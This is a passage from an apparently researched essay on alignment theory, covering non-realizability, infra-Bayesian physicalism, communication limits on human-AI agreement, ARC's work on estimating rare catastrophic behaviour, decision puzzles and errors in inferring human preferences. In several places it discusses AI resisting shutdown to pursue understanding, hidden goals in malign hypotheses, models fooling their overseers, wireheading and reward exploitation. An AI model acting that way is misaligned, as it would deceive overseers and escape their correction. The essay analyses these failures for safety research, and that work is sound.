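Kosoy responds by getting rid of the bridge rules. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Appel, a hypothesis describes the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code, searches the universe for places where that code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. Hypotheses about our universe are then no longer penalized for having to specify the position of one camera, so the attackers lose their main advantage. Kosoy conjectures that agents of this type in the same universe would come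 to agree, which would prevent an AI from concluding that it lives in a simulation when people with the same evidence would not. At the time of the interview, she and Appel had not yet proved this, or any bound on such an agent's losses. She also thought that some ordinary agents might discover physicalism, which would reduce the danger without any change to their design.

### What it costs to agree

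Even if the AI and its users had correct models and no hostile hypotheses, they would still have to communicate. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi asks how much they must tell each other before they agree on what is good.

In this framework, N agents, some human and some artificial, consider M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information about the state, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree if, for each objective and each pair of agents, the pair's expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and are not trying to deceive each other. They know what kind of information the others have, though not its content, and their priors may differ.

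Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits. The proof in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives all the agents the same uniform prior over a finite set of states. Every state has a positive probability, so the setting is realizable and the cost remains.

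With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits, ignoring an unspecified constant. That is roughly 83 kilobytes, less than an ordinary photograph. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows in proportion to the number of possible states. A hundred independent yes-or-no facts produce about 10³⁰ states, and no one could exchange that many bits. Nayebi has this case in mind when calling it intractable to encode "all human values".

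The theorem shows that hard objectives exist, but not whether human values are among them. They may not be, since someone who knows a friend's views on 500 questions can often guess the next 500. Nayebi argues in a talk on the work that anything inefficient for ideal agents should be avoided in practice, since real agents will only do worse. That is true when both face the same objectives, but real objectives may be much easier than the ones in the proof.

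Differences between the agents' priors can add a far larger cost. For one class of protocols, in which agents first construct a common prior and no single bit can change their beliefs too abruptly, the lower bound in the worst case is of order

$$M N^2\left(D\nu+\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the priors are. With 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. If ν is 0.1, the term Dν is about 107 million, while log(1/ε) is about seven for a tolerance of 0.01. If the agents already share a prior, ν is zero and the large term disappears. This makes a common prior valuable in a way that realizability isn't, because two agents can each give the truth some weight and still start far apart. In the talk, Nayebi recommends pretraining AI systems on human preferences partly to bring the priors closer.

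Ideal agents can always reach agreement, and Nayebi gives an algorithm for doing so. For agents with limited computing power that learn about a task by sampling it and exchange noisy messages, the computation required can grow exponentially with D. An example in the talk needs more computational steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. However, the example requires limited agents to be indistinguishable from perfectly rational ones on every task, which is far more than most users need.

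Nayebi's more practical result is that when D is large and the agents can only take a limited number of samples, they will miss some rare states where the loss is high. He concludes that no reward function is safe from exploitation everywhere, and that people should agree on a short list of values and concentrate oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

### Where Byrnes and ARC would start

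Steven Byrnes, the sympathetic critic who wanted to address the off-switch problem directly, would also address other failures directly. One is wireheading, where an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Another is an ontological crisis, where an agent improves its model of the world and finds that the concepts in its goal no longer fit the new model. He suspects that any proof that a very capable AI performs well would have to discuss these failures at length.

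His main reason concerns how an AI gets good hypotheses. Suppose its job is to predict whether an idea in a researcher's next blog post will work out. To do this better than the researcher, it has to think of the idea independently and follow its consequences. Byrnes doubts that an AI can do this by reweighting a fixed list of hypotheses. He expects it to need something like reinforcement learning applied to its own thoughts, where it chooses what to think about and gets rewarded for useful new concepts. An AI that pursues understanding this way may realize that it would understand more if nobody could switch it off.

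Byrnes therefore considers building a really good prior almost as hard as the whole safety problem. If he is right, it is misleading to imagine an AI that already has a perfect prior, because the danger arises before it has one. But he worries that a goal-directed process produces the hypotheses, which would be dangerous even if the process eventually found the truth, so his argument doesn't make non-realizability central.

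Kosoy accepts much of this. She regards hidden goals in a learning system as a case of malign hypotheses in its prior, and she wants to formalize learning about one's own thoughts. But she doesn't think a proof must list every failure. A proof that a cryptographic protocol is secure covers all attacks that its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of. Byrnes could answer that some designs will satisfy the assumptions only if they include a specific remedy, and then the proof has to deal with that remedy.

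At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the most urgent question is how to detect disastrous behaviour too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. A developer who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If people then use the model a billion times, the expected number of catastrophes is about a thousand.

A researcher at ARC, giving his own view in a 2026 account of its work, hopes to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the model's weights. The method must not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. His example is estimating the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers do, ordinary sampling puts the share at 52 per cent. His method starts by presuming the share is one half and does not use the results to revise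 its estimate for the unchecked numbers, so the overall estimate barely moves from 50 per cent.

The presumption may be false for neural networks, just as it may be for numbers. When it is, ARC expects to find some structure that explains why and to add it to the estimate. Someone could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that its structure is undetectable, so ARC plans to watch for structure as training creates it. Developers would then train the model until the estimated probability of catastrophe was acceptably low. The researcher admits that he and his colleagues don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of the structure they need to find.

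The plan gives non-realizability a small role. To estimate how a model will behave on real inputs, developers probably need a prior over where those inputs come from, and that prior may not include the true source. The researcher isn't very worried by this because training has optimized the model's weights to look good to people and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the data to fool anyone. He is therefore content to learn about the data from samples. This argument is persuasive when the inputs are requests for homework help, but less persuasive when an attacker chooses inputs to fool the model.

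He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align the model to. One difficulty is rewarding an AI for making the world better rather than for persuading its user that the world is better, which is the same problem as in the bribed clerk example. With an exact model of the world, the AI could predict the effects of both but would still have no reason to prefer the honest option.

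### If every problem has to be solved

Kosoy's view that researchers must understand every fundamental aspect of agency fits her method. On AXRP she said that she starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that leave something worth proving, then removes them one at a time. This lets her work separately on problems that are connected in reality, but she said that "eventually you need to solve all of them" and combine the results.

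On this approach, researchers may temporarily assume realizability while studying traps, or assume that there are no traps while studying non-realizability. The finished theory must handle both problems without these assumptions, so neither has priority.

Reversing the thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. A complete theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth would not help the agent that has to choose between A and B, because its hypotheses already include the truth. Likewise, a complete theory of traps would not stop Bob from losing his bets with Omega, because none of those bets is irreversible.

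Non-realizability could still be central if solving the other problems depended on solving it. Some of Kosoy's work suggests that it might. Her answer to malign hypotheses builds on infra-Bayesianism, and so does the vocabulary of hidden states she hopes to use to express goals.

Her most ambitious approach to traps also leads back to non-realizability. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she proposes an agent that can run programs on a computer and learn from their outputs, much as it learns from the outside world. Such an agent can hold the hypothesis "the world behaves like this program" even if the program takes far too much computation to run. In principle, its hypothesis class can then contain any computable world. But the agent also needs beliefs about what programs would output, and no computable hypothesis predicts all of those outputs correctly, so non-realizability returns in the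 agent's beliefs about computation.

Not all of these problems depend on non-realizability. Delegating to a person who avoids traps, or excusing an agent for not knowing a password, requires no new kind of hypothesis, and communication still takes some resources even when everyone shares a prior that includes the truth. The case for a common source is stronger for problems in which agents reason about themselves, about each other, or about someone who has predicted their choices.

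## Whether self-reference, games and decision puzzles are the same problem

The best argument for treating non-realizability as central is Kosoy's suggestion on AXRP that self-reference, games between agents and decision puzzles are all cases of it. If she is right, one theory of non-realizable learning might deal with all three.

But a missing hypothesis may not cause the trouble in every case. As with traps and passwords, we can test this by supposing that the agent's hypothesis class contains the truth. If the trouble disappears, the puzzle was a case of non-realizability. If it remains, the agent needs something else besides a class that contains the truth.

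### Forecasts that an agent can defy

A small calculation shows when an agent can defy a forecast, as in Kosoy's example. Suppose that an agent is about to raise its left or its right hand. It first hears a forecast, the probability p that it will raise the left one, and then does whatever the forecast makes less likely. Its real probability of raising the left hand is

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<\tfrac12\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } p>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

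A forecast p is correct only if f(p) = p, and no number above or below one half satisfies this. More data or a faster computer wouldn't help.

The paradox only arises if the agent hears the forecast and its behavior changes abruptly as the forecast varies. An observer who keeps the forecast secret can predict the agent perfectly. If the agent's behavior changes smoothly with the forecast, the agent can hear a forecast that is still correct. For example, if an agent told that it will raise its left hand with probability p does so with probability 0.9 − 0.5p, a forecast of 0.6 is correct.

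A program can therefore represent a good deal about itself. It can contain a complete copy of its own source code, although it may have to run the code to determine what it will do. It can store general facts about itself, such as that a timer always stops it after one second. It can also run a model of itself that takes little compute and is right nine times in ten.

Some designs depend on this kind of self-prediction. Planning normally means comparing whole sequences of actions, and with ten options at each of ten steps there are ten billion sequences. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares only the ten possible next actions and predicts its own later behaviour the same way it predicts the rest of the world. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues suggest that people plan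 in a similar way, without knowing which strategy they will end up following. They also construct a class of strategies that contains Self-AIXI's own. The original proposal had assumed that such a class exists without proving it. They still see gaps in the argument that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI.

So an agent that has to forecast its own choices with limited computing power faces non-realizability, because it cannot include an exact model of itself among its hypotheses. The hypothesis class constructed by Wyeth and colleagues removes this problem for an idealized agent.

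### Two players who each try to contain the other

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets three coins if both cooperate and one coin if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five coins and the other gets none.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of such games learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth about each other's strategies. If each player also acts optimally given its beliefs, their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

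The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other, so a set of strategies has to include the best replies to beliefs about that same set. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example of such a set. Each strategy in it cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. If a player is sure that its opponent will first defect in round 10, its best reply is to defect from round 9, and that strategy is also in the set.

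This no longer holds if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected as a precaution may now want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will return to cooperating, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes the result as an infinite loop in which Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice.

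Larger sets run into a theorem that John Nachbar published in 1997. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, no set of strategies can meet four conditions in a broad family of games:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every randomized strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability.
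- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

Matching pennies shows the conflict. One player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. If the first player follows a deterministic strategy and the second learns to predict it, the second wins every round, so the first should have played differently. Both players can be rational and understand each other only if they randomize. But a Bayesian has a reason to randomize only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the payoffs almost always eliminate such ties.

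### Oracles that put the opponent back in the class

A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if the program consults the oracle. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. If the program sometimes runs forever, the oracle determines how to assign the missing probability.

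This is enough to handle a program that defies predictions about itself. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely one. The oracle has to answer at random with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. The random answer supplies the value f(½) = ½ that was missing from the example with the two hands.

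With this device, Leike and colleagues built a class that contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies to a wide range of priors over the class. They also proved that players who don't know which game they are in converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acting on it for a while, and then picking again. No computer can run a reflective oracle. A program can get ever closer to the answers of at least one, but it can't compute how close it is.

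Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the players must use the same one. This amounts to assuming that somebody designed the players to be compatible. The oracles differ because each can assign the missing probabilities differently. Alice's class covers programs that consult her oracle, so if Bob consults another one, his strategy may not be in her class.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, in which ordinary Bayesian players know the game. Their 2025 paper gives a solution by constructing a single forecast that assigns every strategy in the class at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. Bayesian players who forecast each other this way eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about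 the current round eventually show heads and tails about half the time each.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the class violates his third condition. The class contains a randomized strategy that goes through a list of all programs, one per round, and does the opposite of the oracle's prediction for each. No deterministic strategy in the class can imitate it forever. The exact ties are possible because the oracle's outputs affect how good each action looks to the players. The solution looks most fragile at these ties, since it depends on two values being exactly equal.

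The 2025 paper doesn't answer Kosoy's objection. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The objection loses its force for Self-AIXI, because one agent can easily use the same oracle for itself and its environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats agents and their surroundings as parts of one universe. Each agent has a prior that covers all computable universes and favours simple ones, and it predicts its own actions as well as everything else. The paper proves that such agents have a grain of truth about each other, so each can model the others, their models of it, and so on without end. This result also relies on reflective oracles, so Kosoy's objection still applies to agents built independently by different people.

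These proofs weaken the link between self-reference and non-realizability by showing that idealized agents can include each other in their hypotheses. Real agents lack the computing power and shared oracle needed to do this.

A grain of truth also doesn't ensure that a game goes well. Leike and colleagues note that, with the strategies in Kalai and Lehrer's example, two Bayesian players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever. They predict each other correctly in both cases, but each gets three coins per round when both cooperate and only one when both defect. Which outcome they reach depends on how suspicious they were at the start.

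Kosoy hopes that infra-Bayesianism will not need coordination. A worst-case agent already does as well as possible in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. For other games, she expected in 2021 that one could prove a minimum payoff against any opponent whose strategy has a rational justification. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that minimum would be one coin per round, because always defecting has a rational justification.

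### A false prediction as the best possible outcome

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a box containing $1,000. Omega has already predicted the choice, and put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is already inside. People who follow this advice leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box leave with $1 million.

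Kosoy calls decision puzzles with a predictor, Omega, a special case of non-realizability. If Omega can predict the agent, the agent can't predict Omega, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes Omega exactly. A credal set can leave open what Omega will do.

That alone doesn't solve the puzzle, because a worst-case agent that considers both a full and an empty box possible still takes both boxes. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a rule they call the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever proves a prediction false.

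| Agent's plan | If the closed box is full | If it is empty | Ordinary worst case | Worst case with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0, prediction false | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000, prediction false | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent ignores the outcomes in which Omega is wrong and takes only the closed box. It never discovers that the reward is imaginary, because Omega is always right. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial version, in which a false prediction is impossible under the hypothesis. The set of distributions that could follow a false prediction is then empty, and by convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

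One can object that this assumes the answer, because crossing out the two cells with false predictions would have the same effect. An agent can also choose the closed box without credal sets by using evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Kosoy replies that evidential decision theory fails in other puzzles. She also wants the agent to learn for itself that Omega's predictions hold, rather than have the right answer written into it. She says that in a repeated version of the game, the agent will do so and converge to the best policy if its prior includes a suitable hypothesis.

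Newcomb's problem thus passes the test, since the trouble disappears once the agent has the right hypothesis. But that hypothesis, "Omega always predicts me correctly", is simple enough for the agent. It is missing because hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe what follows each action and can't refer to the agent's policy as a whole.

### When nobody tests the prediction

The trick fails when both boxes are transparent. In this version of the puzzle, Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the large box full.

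Suppose the agent plans to do that. In the worst case, Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes and leaves the large one empty. The agent sees the empty box, so nobody finds out what it would have done with a full one. The prediction is wrong but never proved false, so the infinite reward doesn't apply. The agent gets at most $1,000, which it could also have had by planning to take both boxes.

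The trick does work if Omega decides whether to fill the large box by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it *empty*. An agent that would take only the large box even when it is empty proves Omega wrong whenever Omega leaves it empty, so in the worst case the box is full. In general, the trick fails if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

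A little randomness makes the failure disappear. Suppose that the large box is full one time in a thousand whatever Omega predicts. A wrong prediction about the full box now has some chance of being exposed, and a small chance of an infinite reward is still worth infinitely much. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind can therefore count on $1 million. If it plans to take everything, it can count on only

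$$0.999\times 1{,}000+0.001\times 1{,}001{,}000=2{,}000$$

dollars. Kosoy suggests that the agent could introduce such noise itself by occasionally acting at random, as learning agents often do anyway. Another repair gives impossible situations an infinitely small probability, which complicates the mathematics. She called both repairs "a little hacky" and was also willing to consider puzzles of this kind unfair.

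### Puzzles that remain when the hypotheses are right

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay expects

$$\tfrac12(1{,}000{,}000)-\tfrac12(100)=499{,}950$$

dollars before the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, however, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $100 and refuses.

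This agent may know the rules exactly, but it refuses to pay because updating on heads makes it disregard the branch where paying would have made it rich. Credal sets don't help on their own, and Kosoy herself uses the example to show what goes wrong if an agent simply updates every distribution in its set.

A simpler example from Appel and Kosoy needs no predictor. An agent sees a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two games and doesn't know which. In the first, it gets one point for naming the side that came up. In the second, it gets half a point on tails whatever it says. On heads, it gets one point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". The agent should say "tails" on tails, so only its answer on heads is in question.

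| Answer on heads | Expected reward, first game | Expected reward, second game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, "tails" is the better answer. After heads comes up, each answer wins nothing in one of the games, so a worst-case agent that has forgotten the tails branch rates the answers equally. Appel and Kosoy have the agent keep a record of what it would have expected on tails, which restores the original comparison. The problem was the agent's rule for updating, not a missing hypothesis, since the true game was already among its hypotheses.

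Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of decision theory, describes a harder case, Troll Bridge, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. But if it crosses only because its system of logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

An agent that reasons by proof can refuse to cross a bridge that would have held. If it could prove that crossing ends badly, it would cross only if its logic were inconsistent, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing ends badly, crossing does end badly. The agent can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem, a system that proves this kind of conditional about a statement also proves the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing ends badly and doesn't cross.

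The agent is right about the troll, but it reasons badly about an action that it has proved it won't take. Demski proposes letting the agent's expectations about hypothetical actions differ from what it can prove about them, as long as the two agree in real situations. He hadn't yet worked out a theory that does this. A learning agent that doesn't reason by proof might avoid the difficulty, but he wants a solution for agents that fully respect logic. In a sketch of one approach to such reasoning, he lists realizability as one of several assumptions it would need, and thinks a result that relies on it might be "enough for a start".

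Demski also doubts that infra-Bayesianism fully solves non-realizability itself. A Bayesian with no best hypothesis can keep switching between several that recommend incompatible strategies, and Demski wasn't sure that an infra-Bayesian avoids this. He adds that an infra-Bayesian learns only the most useful of its partial hypotheses. Suppose every second bit of a sequence is zero, and the first, fifth, ninth and so on are one. An agent that bets on individual bits could win three coins for every four bits. If it learns only the first pattern, it wins two. A hypothesis that combines the patterns would fix this, but somebody would have to include it in the prior. *Logical induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, guarantees that an agent learns every pattern of this kind, but Demski leaves open how much this helps the agent act well.

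### One problem or four

In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Demski and Scott Garrabrant proposed a different common source, the fact that an agent is part of the world it acts in. The agent is therefore smaller than that world, and other parts of the world can examine, copy or change it. Demski and Garrabrant divide the consequences into four connected problems. The agent has to make decisions about a situation it is part of, model a world larger than itself, hand tasks to successors that may be more capable than it is, and keep its own parts from working against it.

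Non-realizability belongs to the second of these, and a perfect world-model wouldn't solve the rest. An agent that knows exactly what its successor will do still has to decide what it wants the successor to do. The hostile hypotheses Christiano described are parts of an agent that work against it, and they can take control even if the true hypothesis is in the prior.

Kosoy's descriptions partly support this division. In the 2021 interview, she called self-reflection and decision theory special cases of non-realizability, but described embedded agency only as "closely related" to it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she treats the grain-of-truth problem as part of non-realizability, but cites Demski and Garrabrant under a separate problem on her list, the privileged position of AIXI-like agents.

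Her reduction is strongest for games, where independently built agents can't include each other in their hypotheses. It also holds for exact self-prediction and, in a looser sense, for Newcomb's problem. It fails for counterfactual mugging, Troll Bridge and the choice between cooperating forever and defecting forever, because these problems remain even when the agent's hypotheses are correct. They arise because the agent is part of a world where others can predict and respond to it. So embeddedness is a better candidate than non-realizability for what all these puzzles have in common.

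## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

An AI that learns what people want needs hypotheses about people as well as about the world. It cannot observe wants directly, so it has to infer them from what people do, using a model of how wants lead to behaviour. If none of the models it considers fits the person, the setting is non-realizable even if the AI understands the physical world perfectly.

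*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of this kind of inference. It starts with a policy and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for doing this. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert can use any reward function that improves the copying, whether or not it matches what the expert wants. An AI that is meant to serve someone has to be right about what that person wants. They add that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, so they don't expect anyone to build a model free of error.

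### A slip that looks like a preference

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models of a person. In the simplest, the person always acts optimally. In another, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The third, *Boltzmann rationality*, is a model of noisy choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If u(A) and u(B) are the values of two options to the person, the chance of choosing A is

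$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

where the temperature parameter β, a positive number, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Developers use the same formula to train language models on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns scores that make their choices as probable as possible.

Now suppose that an office worker prefers soup (A) to salad (B), but the app for ordering lunch preselects the salad. In a hurry, the worker leaves it selected seven days out of ten, and so orders soup only 30 per cent of the time. With β set to 1, the model infers

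$$u(A)-u(B)=\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx-0.85$$

and concludes that the worker prefers salad.

More data make the AI more certain of this mistake. Suppose it compares a difference of −0.85, which predicts soup 30 per cent of the time, with a difference of +0.85, which predicts soup 70 per cent of the time. Each salad multiplies the odds in favour of −0.85, the wrong answer, by 7/3, and each soup divides them by the same amount. The odds are about 30 to one after ten lunches, three of them soup, and about 500 trillion to one after a hundred lunches, thirty of them soup. If the AI takes over the ordering, it orders salad every day.

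In this model, anyone who prefers soup must order it more than half the time. No setting of the model therefore describes the worker, who prefers soup but orders it on only 30 per cent of days. The AI still predicts that frequency exactly.

The error can spread to choices where the worker makes no slips. Kosoy described the general problem on AXRP in 2022. A Bayesian may have the right hypothesis about the even bits of a sequence and still fail to learn it, because none of its hypotheses fits the odd bits. Suppose the worker also orders 100 lunches at a counter, where nothing is preselected, and chooses soup 90 times. If the AI combines these with 900 orders from the app, 270 of them soup, then 360 of the 1,000 orders are soup. With a single utility difference for both places, the AI infers ln(0.36/0.64), or about −0.58, because the careless choices outnumber and outweigh the careful ones.

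Preference training has the same weakness. Suppose answer A is correct and answer B is wrong but sounds more confident. Raters would prefer A if they checked, but most don't, so they pick A only 30 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores B 0.85 higher than A, and training a language model to score higher pushes it towards B.

The same data can come from raters who make no mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 raters value A 10 points more than B, and the other 70 value B one point more than A. Giving everyone A would be better by 230 points in total, but a model that assumes all the raters share one utility function again infers −0.85.

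### Whether behaviour can reveal wants at all

Giving the AI more models of the worker, including some that allow for slips, isn't enough to solve the problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's biases. The AI observes only the policy π, and any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits it.

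Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour regardless. At least four explanations fit the worker's lunches:

| What the worker wants | How the worker chooses | Share of soup |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Often overlooks the preselected salad | 30% |
| Salad | Usually picks the better meal | 30% |
| Soup | Usually picks the worse meal | 30% |
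| Neither in particular | Follows a fixed habit | 30% |

Observing more lunches from the app won't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the AI assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function consistent with its observations.

Learning theorists usually break ties like this by favouring explanations that a short program can produce, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this favours the wrong ones. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. "This person wants nothing and simply behaves this way" adds almost nothing to that information, and neither does "this person wants to do exactly what they do". A sensible explanation also has to specify each bias, which takes a longer program. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much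 people will pay for something, and a full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence from psychology and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. A stronger argument doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation produces one in which the person wants the opposite of what they want in the original and is consistently bad at getting it. The reversed explanation is only a few symbols longer, and it predicts exactly the same behaviour.

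Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that it can't get from observing behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

Even if the correct explanation is among the AI's hypotheses with a positive weight, the AI will learn to predict every lunch without learning what the worker wants, so non-realizability doesn't cause this problem. The designer therefore has to choose between a narrow class of human models, which probably leaves out the truth, and a class broad enough to include it, which may also include other explanations that no behaviour can rule out.

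Kosoy thinks behaviour is more informative than this. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she proposes a measure of how goal-directed a policy is. A goal counts as a good explanation of a policy if the policy achieves it well and the goal is simple. Roughly, the measure is the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to achieving the goal, minus the number needed to state the goal. Suppose a chess player's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, no policy shorter than 900 bits wins as often, and the goal of winning takes 50 bits to state. The score is then about 850. The goal of doing exactly what this player does takes about 1,000 bits to state, so its score is close to zero.

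The measure also rules out the reversed explanation, in which a strong chess player wants to lose and is terrible at it. But this relies on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears, because both sides need an assumption. Kosoy is betting that a very general one will be enough.

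It isn't enough if the AI sees only the lunches, since the worker is better at getting salad than soup. Kosoy's better reply to such cases is that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational, and usually change it once they learn about it. The worker might turn off the preselection after seeing a month of orders. A wish for soup might then explain the worker's behaviour, over all the situations the worker could be in, much better than a wish for salad.

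Nobody has proved that such evidence settles the matter in general. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two goals, the goals must be equivalent in a certain local sense. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

### How large an error the inference can tolerate

Even with a good normative assumption, a model of a person will be slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that there is often no guarantee that small errors in the model will produce only small errors in the inferred wants. If there were, psychologists could gradually solve the problem by improving the models.

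They compare reward functions by how they rank policies. The distance between two reward functions is zero if they rank all policies the same way and one if each is the negative of the other. They show that an error in the noisy-choice model is tolerable if and only if the person behaves just as a true noisy chooser with slightly different wants would. The office worker behaves like a noisy chooser with the opposite wants, so the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is one, the maximum.

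Some mistakes do no harm. If the AI has the wrong value of β, it misjudges how strongly the worker prefers one meal, but it still identifies the preferred meal, and its ranking of policies stays the same.

A wrong *discount rate* is far more dangerous. Suppose the AI assumes a rate of 0.95, so a coin one step from now is worth 0.95 coins today. It then can't tell whether a person receives 95 coins on entering a room and pays 100 on leaving it one step later. The later payment is worth 95 coins today, so the two cancel and don't affect what the person does. A bonus of 95,000 and a payment of 100,000 also cancel, so the AI could include them in the reward function it infers without changing its predictions. But if the person's real rate is 0.96, the larger pair is a loss of 1,000 coins per visit and can outweigh everything the person actually cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that however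 small the difference between the two rates, no guarantee can be better than a distance of 0.5.

They prove the same for an AI that is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. So a misspecified model of the environment can make the AI misjudge what the person wants, as well as cause errors that build up over a long plan.

A sensible learner might rule out such a bizarre reward function, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. But they point out that the true reward function must be among those that remain, which means assuming realizability for what the person wants.

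Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a negative theorem, for choices from a continuous range. For any data, and however closely the AI's model must match the real person, they can construct a person who would probably produce those data but wants very different things from what the AI infers. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the data contain one action. If that action is close to 1, the AI infers a preference for high numbers, but the person may prefer numbers near 0 and have an odd weakness for a tiny interval around that action.

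Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the weakness has to occur at exactly the observed action. Under a condition that excludes such abrupt jumps, they prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters θ is limited by the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

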